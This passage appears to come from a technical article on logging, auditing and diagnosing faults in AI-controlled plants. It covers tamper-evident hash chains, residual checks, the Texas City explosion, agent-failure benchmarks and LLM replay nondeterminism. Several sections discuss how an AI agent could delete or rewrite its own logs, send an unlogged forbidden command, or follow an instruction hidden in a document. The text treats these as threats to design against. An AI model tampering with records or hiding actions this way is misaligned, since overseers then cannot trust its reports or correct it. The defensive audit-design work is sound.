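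A 3-second error does not take long to build up. A clock that runs slow by 20 parts per million loses about 1.7 seconds a day, so it would be 3 seconds behind in less than two days. Computers therefore correct their clocks by exchanging messages with a time server, often using a method called the Network Time Protocol. The computer notes when it sends a request (*t*₁) and when the reply arrives (*t*₄). The server notes when it receives the request (*t*₂) and when it replies (*t*₃). The error is then:

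clock error = [(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)] ÷ 2

Suppose the AI's computer sends a request at 10:00:00.000 by its own clock and receives the reply at 10:00:00.021. By the server's clock, the request arrived at 10:00:03.010 and the reply left at 10:00:03.011. The server's times are ahead by 3.010 seconds for the request and 2.990 seconds for the reply. The average is 3.000 seconds, so the AI's clock is that far behind the server's if the messages take equally long in each direction. They spent 20 milliseconds travelling in total, so even if one direction took almost all of that time, the answer would be wrong by no more than 10 milliseconds.

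A recorder's clock should be corrected gradually. If a fast clock jumps back 3 seconds, the same times are recorded twice, and later entries can appear to come before earlier ones. Recording in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which has no summer time, avoids a similar problem when local clocks go back an hour. Entry numbers give a second check on the order, but only among entries from the same recorder.

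Inaccurate timestamps made the blackout of 14 August 2003 harder to investigate. The blackout affected an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, and many of its events were only seconds apart. The U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force's *August 14, 2003 Outage Sequence of Events* (2003), the first official timeline, lists four power lines between Pennsylvania and New York that disconnected within four seconds. But investigators found that some recorded times were wrong. According to ENR's *Unreliability Continues to Haunt the Grid*, some simultaneous events had timestamps up to seven minutes apart.

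Investigators of the 2003 blackout had to identify events with reliable times and check the others against them. Robertson and Boston write that reconstructing the sequence took three months. Missing data caused some of the delay. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) notes that regional grid operators had often not recorded what independently owned generators were doing.

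The first timeline attributes the wrong times to some clocks that did not match the national time standard and some computers that had a backlog of data. Synchronising the clocks would fix only the first problem. If a computer timestamps an event only when it processes it, a backlog makes the timestamp late, however accurate the clock is. The final report therefore recommended adding the time where the measurement takes place, using a signal from GPS satellites, which it said was possible "at a relatively modest cost". In the invented tank, the thermometer or the valve's controller, not the archive, should therefore supply the time of each measurement.

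NERC (2004), the organisation that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, had already called for more synchronised recorders that February. The Task Force wanted regulators to require them at every kind of facility whose data an investigation might need. NERC's standard PRC-002 later included a timing rule. A plant can work out its own clock tolerance from how closely its events follow one another. If two clocks can each be wrong by up to one second, the order of two events is certain only when their recorded times are more than two seconds apart.

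### Making changes visible with a hash chain

Accurate times do not prevent someone from editing the log afterwards. A hash chain makes edits visible by linking each record to all the records before it. It uses hashes, the same short codes that can identify an LLM agent's prompt. If H is the function that calculates them, the rule for record number *i* is:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the record, *h*ᵢ is its hash, and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the record before it. For three of the tank's records, the chain works like this:

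1. The recorder starts with a fixed value, *h*₀, which everyone knows.
2. The first record is "temperature 80.2 °C". The recorder combines it with *h*₀, calculates *h*₁, and stores both the record and *h*₁.
3. The second record is "AI proposed 30%, valve accepted 50%". The recorder combines it with *h*₁ to calculate *h*₂.
4. The third record is "valve position 60%". The recorder combines it with *h*₂ to calculate *h*₃.
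5. To check the log, an auditor starts again from *h*₀, recalculates every hash, and compares the results with the stored ones.

Suppose someone changes the second record to "AI proposed 60%" to make the AI appear responsible for the overheating. The recalculated *h*₂ no longer matches the stored one. If the person replaces *h*₂ as well, *h*₃ stops matching, because the recorder calculated it from the original *h*₂. To hide the edit, the person would have to recalculate every hash from that point to the end of the log. Deleting a record from the middle or swapping two records also breaks the chain.

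The format has to be exact because "80" and "80.0" are the same temperature but have different hashes. A program that saves the log again with fewer decimal places will therefore appear to have tampered with it. *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids this with an encoding that allows only one way to write each entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, also numbers each entry. Its checking program reports where the chain first breaks and whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong link or a changed entry.

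The calculations take little time. In tests of *Agent Flight Recorder*, the full system took a median of about 48 microseconds to record an entry, and each entry took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. At that speed, recording the invented tank's 34,560 daily entries would take less than two seconds of computing.

### Why someone outside needs the last hash

A hash chain alone doesn't protect the end of a log. If someone deletes the last five of 100 records, the remaining 95 still form a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested for this weakness by editing or deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but not at the tenth, the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The last entries often matter most because they cover the moments before a crash or a trip.

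A more serious problem is that the formula is not secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the whole chain, and the new version will pass every check. An operator could keep two versions and show one to the auditor and the other to the insurer.

The plant can address both problems by regularly giving the latest hash to someone who is outside its control and can't change the log. An auditor who holds *h*₁₀₀ can tell that a log ending at record 95 is incomplete, and a rewritten log will produce a different *h*₁₀₀. The hash is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the plant. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs the log, outsiders still have to trust the operator, even if the log accepts only additions.

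An attacker who takes over the tank's recorder can rewrite everything logged since the last hash was sent without leaving a mismatch. If the recorder sends a hash every hour, that could be up to an hour of records. *Agent Flight Recorder* publishes its hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. But it says that storage which physically prevents overwriting is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper when the parties already agree on an auditor. Most plants already have an auditor or a regulator, so the blockchain adds little for them.

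A hash stored outside the log can prove that a record has changed, but the plant needs a second copy of the log on another machine to restore the original.

### Records that were false or missing from the start

A hash chain protects whatever the recorder receives, including errors. If a faulty thermometer reads 79 °C while the tank is at 85 °C, the chain will preserve the 79 °C reading.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with a coding agent. The program that runs the agent, called a harness, also writes its log. They added a hash chain to one harness's log, then made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

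The same study found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, lost data without any interference. The harness accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and a similar fault, 19 of 28 logs in one set of runs lacked tool calls the model had made, and nothing in those logs indicated a gap.

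Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, a majority of the human readers noticed the change in only 37% of them and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered logs. The AI readers either missed about half the changes or raised many more false alarms.

Detection improved when a second log, kept outside the harness, captured the messages between the harness and the model. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The exact rates may not apply to a factory, because the tests used software tasks and alterations designed by the researchers. But the second log helped because a missing entry can be detected only by comparison with a record that includes it, which is also true in a factory.

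Zhao proves a general version of this. Suppose the tank's AI sends three permitted commands and logs all three. In a second case, it also sends a forbidden command and doesn't log it. The AI's log and its hashes are identical in both cases, so no check of that log alone can establish that the AI obeyed its limits, even if an outside auditor holds the hashes.

A plant has an advantage over most users of software agents because its equipment can keep its own record. The tank's valve controller can log every command it receives. The recorder should compare this log with the AI's log and look for commands that appear in only one of them. A command that appears only in the AI's log was probably lost or never sent, while one that appears only in the valve controller's log came from an unrecorded action or another sender. This comparison would reveal events like the set-point changes at the Korean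 air-drying plant that came from outside the agent's server.

An auditor needs more evidence to show that an AI never did something than to show that it did. One authentic record of the AI setting a tank to 82 °C disproves the claim that it never set the tank above 80 °C. Supporting that claim requires evidence that no command is missing from the records, so every command has to pass through a point where something other than the AI records it.

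### Keeping the AI away from past records

All of these protections weaken if the AI can change its own records. Even without intending to deceive anyone, an LLM agent might delete old logs because it was told to free disk space and they are large, or because someone hid an instruction to delete them in a document it reads. If the AI runs under an account that can write to the log, it can also recalculate the hashes.

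Telling an agent in its prompt to leave the logs alone is not enough. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) note that later text can override safety instructions that only the model enforces. They argue that designers should treat the model as an untrusted user of a computer and pass its requests through software that enforces the rules. In all four popular assistant agents they examined, file access was controlled with the same privileges as the code handling the agent's input. None of these agents runs a plant, but a plant that installs an agent and its logger under one account would have the same weakness.

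For the invented tank, the recorder should run on a separate machine, under an account that the AI cannot use. The AI's software may submit entries but should not be able to edit or delete them. The recorder adds each entry's number, time of receipt and hash. It should also receive the temperature and valve position directly from the equipment, so that a fault in the AI's software can't distort them.

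Some AI systems need to read past records. The hotel controller described earlier learns each night from the building's data, and a read-only copy is enough for that. Write access would add a danger, because any value the controller changed by mistake would become training data for its next version.

The same restriction should apply to the people who maintain the AI, since they may have reasons to hide a mistake. If an operator gives the wrong reason for an intervention, she should add a correction that refers to the first entry, so that both remain visible. Plants may have to erase some data, such as old video of staff. *aiAuthZ* hashes a short code for the sensitive content instead of the content itself. A plant can then erase the content and record the erasure as a new entry without breaking the chain.

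An attacker who takes full control of the recorder can write false new entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* states this limit and guarantees only that changes to entries recorded before the attack can be detected. If the valve's controller keeps its own log on another machine, the attacker would have to falsify that log too.

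## How do the records locate a fault?

When something goes wrong, an engineer can follow one command around the control loop and compare two fields of the record at each stage. If two fields that should agree don't, the engineer can narrow the search to the equipment or software between them.

### Six comparisons

For the invented tank, the comparisons are:

| Question | Fields to compare | Where a mismatch points |
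|---|---|---|
| Was the reading true? | The temperature the AI received, and a second thermometer | The thermometer, its wiring, or software that altered the reading |
| Was the command reasonable given the reading? | The reading and set point, and the valve setting the AI proposed | The AI or its instructions |
| Did the valve's controller accept the command? | The proposed value, the value after limit checks, and the accepted value | The checks, the network, or a switch left in local control |
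| Did the valve obey? | The accepted value and the measured position | The valve, its motor, or its position sensor |
| Did the tank respond as predicted? | The measured heating, and the heating predicted from the valve position | The steam supply, a leak, or the prediction itself |
| Did an intervention alter the result? | The intervention record, and the outcomes before and after it | A person's action or a trip |

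The order of the questions matters because each answer relies on the ones before it. An engineer who starts with the second question might blame the AI for opening the steam valve on a tank at 80 °C, even though the AI had received a reading of 70 °C.

The second question is the hardest to answer because the engineer can't recalculate a learned controller's command from a short formula. She can instead look up what the AI did in similar states or replay the decision, though replaying it has its own difficulties.

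She should finish the list even after finding a mismatch, because equipment can have two faults at once. An intervention can also look like a fault. If an operator has closed the hand valve on the steam line, the tank will cool even though its control valve is open, and anyone without the intervention record will think the boiler has failed.

### Comparing the response with a prediction

The fifth comparison needs a prediction of how the tank should behave. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is called the residual:

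*r* = measured response − predicted response

A residual near zero means that the equipment behaved as expected. The prediction can come from physics, a simulator, or a formula fitted to records of normal days. Suppose the records of the invented tank give this formula:

predicted heating (°C a minute) = 0.032 × valve position (%) − 0.54

The 0.54 is the heat the tank loses to its surroundings. The formula is for a smaller batch than in the earlier trace, so the tank heats faster at the same valve position.

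Now suppose both thermometers read 79.5 °C and the set point is 80 °C. The AI proposes a valve setting of 20%, the checks leave it unchanged, and the valve's controller accepts 20%. Over the next minute, the position sensor reports 45% and the tank heats by 0.9 °C. The engineer can calculate two residuals:

- **From the accepted command.** A valve at 20% should heat the tank by 0.032 × 20 − 0.54 = 0.1 °C a minute. The residual is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
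- **From the measured position.** A valve at 45% should heat it by 0.032 × 45 − 0.54 = 0.9 °C a minute. The residual is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

The tank received more steam than the AI commanded, but it heated as expected with the valve at 45%. The fault therefore lies between the accepted command and the valve, perhaps in the motor that moves the valve. The position sensor is probably working, because the heating matches its reading. If the sensor had been wrong and the valve had been at 20%, the tank would have heated by only 0.1 °C.

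### When two thermometers disagree

A false reading leaves a different pattern. Suppose the tank is at 79 °C when the AI's thermometer sticks at that reading. The AI keeps trying to reach 80 °C, so it holds the valve at 40%. The valve's controller accepts the command, and the valve stays at 40%. Eight minutes later, the stuck thermometer still reads 79 °C, but the second one reads 85 °C.

The thermometers disagree, so at least one is wrong. With steam at 40%, the formula predicts that the tank warms by 0.74 °C a minute, or 5.9 °C in eight minutes, which would bring it to 84.9 °C. The second thermometer fits this prediction, so the first is at fault. Replacing the valve wouldn't help, and neither would retraining the AI, whose command was reasonable for a tank at 79 °C.

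Several faults of the invented tank can be told apart this way:

| Fault | Accepted command and valve position | Residual calculated from valve position | Two thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve stuck too far open | Differ | Near zero | Agree |
| Position sensor reads too high | Differ | Below zero | Agree |
| Steam leaks past the valve | Agree | Above zero | Agree |
| AI's thermometer frozen while the tank heats | Agree | Below zero | Disagree |

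Some faults produce the same pattern in the records. Unusually hot steam would produce the same readings as a leak, so the engineer would need another measurement, such as the steam's temperature, to tell them apart. Two thermometers can also agree on a wrong temperature because the same faulty electronics supply both readings.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Real residuals are never exactly zero, so the plant needs a threshold above which a residual counts as abnormal. Suppose the software calculates one residual a minute. On normal days the residuals follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 0.1 °C a minute. The choice of threshold then has a large effect on false alarms:

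| Threshold (°C a minute, above or below zero) | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 4 a day |
| 0.4 | About 1 every 11 days |
| 0.5 | About 1 every 3 years |

The stuck valve's residual of 0.8 would exceed any of these. A small leak that adds 0.2 °C a minute is harder to detect because it would push the residual above 0.5 only about twice a day, which an operator could easily dismiss as chance. Averaging the residual over 60 minutes helps because random errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 0.013, far below the leak's steady 0.2. Averaging delays detection by an hour, so it makes sense to run a fast check with a high threshold alongside a slow check with a low one.

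Real residuals usually have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, for example while operators are loading a batch, so it is safer to set the threshold from recorded normal days. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, do this for a monitor of software agents. They choose the share of successful runs that the monitor may flag, 10% in their main results, and set the threshold from those runs alone. This suits a plant, which has many normal days and few recorded faults.

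A 10% false-alarm rate would overwhelm an operator, however. If one hour in 1,000 contains a fault, a monitor that catches every fault would still raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that when failures are rare, such a monitor should rank runs for people to review rather than replace their review.

### The Texas City refinery explosion

A comparison between measurements could have exposed the false reading that preceded the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. No AI was involved. Operators were restarting a 170-foot tower that separates hydrocarbons, and they overfilled it with flammable liquid. The tower's level transmitter covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) compares its readings with the levels that investigators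 later calculated:

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Each reading was plausible. The operator at the control board believed the level normally fell as the tower heated up, so the slow decline looked normal for a start-up.

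The flow readings contradicted it. At 10:10 a.m., 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower and the display showed 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was itself false, because the outlet valve was shut and probably nothing was leaving. Even so, the two numbers implied that the tower was gaining liquid:

20,000 − 4,100 = 15,900 barrels a day, or about 660 an hour

The calculation therefore predicted a rising level, but the measured level was falling. An engineer could see this discrepancy without knowing the tower's dimensions. The calculation was possible more than three hours before the explosion at 1:20 p.m.

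One harmless explanation was that liquid was filling the pipes and heat exchangers, which had lowered the level in earlier start-ups. But the night shift had already filled that equipment, though its short logbook entry didn't make this clear to the day operator. Pipes also have a limited volume, so they can't absorb 660 barrels an hour indefinitely. If both flow meters were accurate to 1%, their errors could account for only about 10 barrels an hour.

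The control system showed the inflow and outflow on different screens and didn't calculate the balance between them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that poor displays also contributed to explosions at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. The British safety regulator had responded by recommending that control systems show an overview of the process, with a summary of what enters and leaves where appropriate.

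The level readings failed a simpler check during the night. The tower had two high-level alarms, one at a reading of 72% and a separate one at about 78%. The night shift filled the tower to a reading of 99%. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m., but the second never did. If software had recorded that the second alarm should have sounded and didn't, the day shift could have known that the backup was broken. Instead, the operator took the lack of a second alarm as confirmation that the level was normal. He couldn't check the level by eye because the tower's sight glass had been unreadable for years.

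The balance check could have warned the operators in the morning, but it wasn't a substitute for a working level transmitter. By 1:04 p.m., more liquid was leaving the tower than entering, yet the level kept rising because the liquid was expanding as it heated. The check would therefore have shown an improvement just as the tower was about to overflow. The false level reading wasn't the only cause of the accident. The investigators also criticised the refinery's staffing, training and start-up procedures, and its managers' decision to postpone repairs to the transmitter.

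### Why the first abnormal record may not be the cause

The first abnormal entry in the records may be unrelated to the fault. In the invented trace of the stuck valve, that entry is the AI's request for 82 °C, which was refused and played no part in the overheating.

Even when the clocks agree, an effect can appear in the log before its cause. For example, if the steam pressure rises by 8% but its alarm sounds only at 10%, the tank's temperature may set off the first alarm. The cause may also be missing from the log, as when a technician adjusts a valve and records it only on paper. Software agents have a similar gap. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) warns that many models don't reveal their reasoning, so an error in that reasoning may become visible only in a later step.

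At Texas City, rising liquid in the tower compressed the nitrogen above it, which raised the pressure. The crew noticed the high pressure at 12:41 p.m. and thought the bottom of the tower was overheating, as had happened in earlier start-ups. They opened a valve, which relieved the pressure but did not stop the liquid from rising.

A better test is whether the failure would still have happened if one recorded step had been different. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to define a "decisive error" in a group of software agents. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps proceed correctly, would have made the task succeed. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive error.

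The tank's formula allows a rough version of the test. With the valve stuck at 45%, the tank would heat from 79.5 °C to the 85 °C alarm limit in about six minutes. If the valve had moved to 20% as commanded, the tank would have taken 55 minutes, long enough for the AI to reduce the steam. The stuck valve therefore passes the test, but a refused set-point request fails it because removing the request would change nothing.

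*DeFA* (2026) gives an example from a software task. One agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reports the resulting count. All three steps are in the chain that led to the wrong answer, but the error is in the comparison at step 16, since step 12 only supplied the table.

Choosing only the earliest decisive error can hide another way the failure could have been prevented. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the origin of a failure, where the state first deviated in a way that led to it, from the step whose correction would have avoided it. In the earlier trace, a working valve would have saved the batch, but so would an operator who closed the hand valve in the first minute. The plant should record both points, since the first calls for repairing the valve and the second for warning the operator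 sooner.

### Feedback loops and shared causes

Using software to search months of data for measurements that rise and fall together works poorly on a controlled process, because the controller constantly acts to cancel the effects of faults.

Suppose steam starts leaking past the example tank's valve and adds 0.2 °C a minute. The AI responds by closing the valve from about 17% open to 11%, which keeps the tank at 80 °C. The temperature chart stays flat, so a search for measurements that changed with the temperature won't find the leak. The residual reveals it, because with the valve at 11% the tank should be cooling by about 0.2 °C a minute, but its temperature is steady.

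Feedback can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In cold weather the tank loses more heat, so its temperature dips and the AI opens the valve. Three invented days might look like this:

| Day | Average valve position | Average temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 17% | 80.0 °C |
| Cool | 22% | 79.8 °C |
| Cold | 27% | 79.6 °C |

The temperature is lower on days with more steam, a perfect negative correlation, so a program that relied on correlation would wrongly identify steam as the cause of the cooling. Checking which measurement changed first doesn't fully solve the problem, because in a feedback loop each one repeatedly changes before the other.

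Shared causes can also make a fault hard to locate. If the boiler's pressure falls, two tanks on the same steam line will cool together and both valves will open. The tanks' records will be strongly correlated although neither tank affects the other. The engineer can detect the shared cause only if the record includes the steam pressure. She can then compare periods when the pressure was the same and see whether the correlation disappears.

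The most direct remedy is a small deliberate test. With permission, an engineer could hold the AI's valve command 5 percentage points lower for ten minutes, at a time chosen in advance. The formula predicts that the tank will then heat more slowly, by 0.16 °C a minute. Because the tank's temperature didn't prompt the lower command, a slowdown of that size would be good evidence of the valve's effect. Averaging over the ten minutes reduces the random spread to about 0.03 °C a minute, small enough for the effect to be visible. Repeating the test makes a coincidence less likely.

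### Automated searches of LLM agents' traces

If an LLM agent runs the equipment, part of its trace is text. The agent may have misread a manual dozens of steps before it sent a bad command, and a residual can't reveal that mistake. Researchers have therefore tested whether other software can find the faulty step, but in tasks such as web research and programming, not in running equipment.

Two sets of test problems from 2025 showed how hard it was to locate a fault from the records. For the first, called Who&When, Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step, and they were unsure about 15 to 30% of their answers. An LLM then searched each log by reading it all at once, by reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly splitting the log in half and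 choosing the half it judged to contain the error.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while reading one step at a time usually worked better for finding the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

The second set, from *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), contains 148 traces with 841 marked errors. Models had the harder task of finding each error and naming its type. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did both for 18% of errors in web research and 5% in software repair, or 11% overall. Three of the eight models couldn't read the longest traces in full.

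Results have improved since then. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reused 126 of the Who&When failures, all from short logs. Its best method identified the right step in 45% of them, compared with 12% for random guessing. In 2025, the best score on similar short logs was about 26%, although the two tests weren't set up identically.

Scores are much higher for errors that researchers planted themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), an enlarged set called Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping it only if the run then failed, which makes it clear which step was decisive. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to rank the records in each trace by their words and fragments of words. It found the exact step in 91% of the planted failures it was tested on, but in only 27% of 218 natural failures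 from another collection. The other methods they compared did worse on these natural failures.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found one likely reason for the gap. In one part of Who&When Pro, the method of planting errors had removed the agent's written reasoning from every step after the error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of content, was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these examples scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. In another part, a simple program that judged each step's reasoning separately found 95% of the errors. Duan and colleagues' program also scores records by their wording, so some of its 91% may come from similar clues.

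The method that looks best can depend on whether errors are planted or natural. On a different set of 163 failures, Xu and Gao found that a simple word-based program and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% overall. The program scored higher on planted errors (66% to 48%) but much lower on natural ones (20% to 55%).

A step's position in the record can be as misleading as the record's wording. In the collections that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always naming the last step as the faulty one was right 67 to 96% of the time. Most failures in their own collection were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing. They could confirm a decisive step by replaying the run in only 66 of 596 failures, and naming a single faulty step in the rest was a convention.

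People don't fully agree on the right step either. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which supplied the natural failures for *RecordRoute*, experts first labelled the failures independently. Their agreement on the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

An inexact answer can still save time. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that its method came within five steps of the critical error in 73% of cases, which could leave a person with 11 steps to read instead of a hundred. In *DataTrace* (2026), a weaker model that missed the cause usually stopped between the cause and the symptom, so it made sense to look further back. Another model named no cause in 60% of cases but was right in 88% of the others. For a plant, "unknown" is often better than a wrong answer that leads someone to replace a working valve.

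### How far these results apply to equipment

These scores can't be used to predict how often software would find a fault in a plant, because the test problems contain no valves, thermometers or physical delays. Equipment should be easier to diagnose than software agents in some ways, because a second thermometer or a flow meter provides evidence that the AI didn't write, and physics limits how a tank can respond. For software agents, researchers have to define what correct behavior looks like. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, a method in which an LLM writes rules that a correct run should satisfy and software checks every step against them. This resembles a residual check, but the tank's formula is easier to verify than a rule written by an LLM.

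In other ways, faults are harder to locate in equipment. Who&When assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step, whereas in a plant the AI, the boiler and the weather all act at once, and their effects overlap for minutes or hours. A valve that wears out over months has no single faulty step. Engineers also can't rerun yesterday's batch with one command corrected, so they rely on a simulator or formula that may be wrong in unusual conditions, which is often when faults occur.

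For a plant run by an LLM agent, these tools are most promising for searching the text part of the trace, such as the documents the agent read and its tool calls. The six comparisons can handle the readings, valves and temperatures. A plant that wants to automate the whole search will probably test it on faults planted in a simulator, since real faults are rare. The gap between 91% and 27% is a good reason to also test it on past faults from the maintenance log and to report the two scores separately.

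## Can the records show why the AI chose a command?

In the invented trace of the stuck valve, the AI asked for a set point of 82 °C when its limit was 80 °C, and the limit check refused. The records show what the AI asked for, but an engineer may also want to know why. That could mean any of these questions:

- What information did the AI have at the time?
- Would the same system make the same request again?
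- What caused the request?

The engineer can answer the first question from good records. To answer the second, she has to run the AI again, and to answer the third, she has to run it again with something changed. Suppose the AI is an LLM agent, and its input that morning included a note from the night shift: "Last batch came out too cool." The record shows that the agent received the note, but not whether the note affected the command. CISA lists this lack of explainability among the risks of AI in industrial plants because it makes errors harder to diagnose and correct.

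### What a replay needs

In a replay, an engineer feeds recorded inputs to the controller again to see what it commands, with the controller disconnected from the equipment. She needs more than the sensor readings:

| What to save | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Every input, in order | A controller that uses earlier readings may treat 80 °C differently after a rise than after a fall |
| The model's weights, the numbers it has learned | A version number identifies the model but can't recreate it |
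| Prompt and memory | The shift note may be in either |
| Tool responses | The same search of the plant's manuals may return a different page today |
| Random seed, the number that starts a random sequence | Some controllers choose partly at random |
| Software settings and type of processor | Different software or hardware may round numbers differently |

This isn't much to save for a learned controller like the one for hotel air conditioning, which has 21 inputs, although the hotel would have to keep each night's model file. If the controller has no random element, replaying the record on the same software and hardware should give the same command. A different command suggests that the record is missing an input or has the wrong version.

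An LLM agent is harder to replay because it also calls tools. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, a system for testing agents in which a tool can return a response chosen in advance. TRACE also saves the full text sent to the model before each call. A plant should save this text too, because the software that assembles it from the prompt, memory and readings may change.

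A replayed agent may call a tool that the original agent never called, so the record has no response to return. The engineer should stop the replay there, because a live response would turn it into a different episode. She can reduce the problem by replaying one decision at a time and supplying the recorded history before each one, so that an early difference can't alter everything that follows.

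### Why a language model may not repeat itself

An LLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position, it calculates the probability of every possible token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks among them. Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most probable token, the same input often produces different answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because a seed controls only the random picking and not the arithmetic behind the probabilities.

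The arithmetic can vary because computers round numbers, so the order of an addition affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each 0.4 disappears in rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. An LLM performs billions of such additions, and a tiny difference can occasionally change which token is most probable.

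Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to how busy the server is. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If a plant uses a shared service, its commands could therefore depend on how many other customers are online.

The lab asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version of this code took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards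 Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in the group's own server software. A slowdown of that size would matter little for the invented tank, where the AI has 10 seconds for each decision.

A private server with a single user can also give different answers to the same request. Many servers save the intermediate calculations for text they have processed and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. This is useful for agents, which resend their whole history at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-step tasks in ten configurations, at zero temperature and with one request at a time. Without reuse, none of the 800 repeated runs differed by a single token. Turning reuse on changed the agent's output in 36 to 91% of tasks, depending on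 the configuration. Repeating the same tasks with reuse on also gave different results in 9 to 78% of cases, because the server still held calculations from earlier work.

When the researchers restored the saved calculations to the same state, the model repeated its answers exactly, so the variation was not random. A replay therefore needs either that state or a server set not to reuse saved calculations. One server's command for erasing the saved calculations reported success but left them in place, so an engineer should check the server's count of how much saved text it used.

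A fresh server also gave identical results when it received the same requests in the same order, but this method is impractical for a plant. After a week, the engineer in the invented tank example would have to replay 60,480 control cycles to reproduce the last one. Turning reuse off from the beginning is simpler, although it makes each request slower and more expensive.

Differences like these matter most when the leading tokens have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the probabilities varied significantly for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all for tokens near 0 or 1. If the server can report the probabilities of the leading tokens, the recorder should save them with each command. If the tank's agent had given "82" a probability of 0.51 and "80" 0.48, the engineer would know that a rounding difference could have reversed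 the choice.

If the plant can't make its model repeatable, it can replay the decision many times and report how often the agent makes the same request. Suppose the tank's agent requests 82 °C in 30 of 50 replays. The best estimate of the true rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If none of the 50 replays produced the request, the true rate would probably be below 6%. In that case, either the original request was rare or the replay lacks something the agent had at the time.

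### Changing one input at a time

Even a perfect replay doesn't show what caused a decision. The engineer can test a possible cause by changing one recorded input, leaving the rest alone, and replaying the decision again. For the invented tank, the results might be:

| Change to the recorded input | Replays requesting 82 °C, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Temperature lowered from 80.0 to 79.0 °C | 29 |
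| Sentence about production targets removed from the prompt | 32 |
| Shift note removed | 3 |

Removing the note cut the rate from 60% to 6%, far more than chance would explain. The note therefore strongly influenced the request. The other two changes had no visible effect, although 50 replays could easily miss an effect of 10 percentage points.

One replay per change would have been almost useless here. Even with unchanged inputs, the agent doesn't request 82 °C in 40% of replays, so a single replay without the note could have seemed to prove that the note was the cause even if it had no effect. A learned controller that always gives the same output for the same inputs needs only one replay per change. An engineer could vary each of the hotel controller's 21 inputs and see how far it moves the valve.

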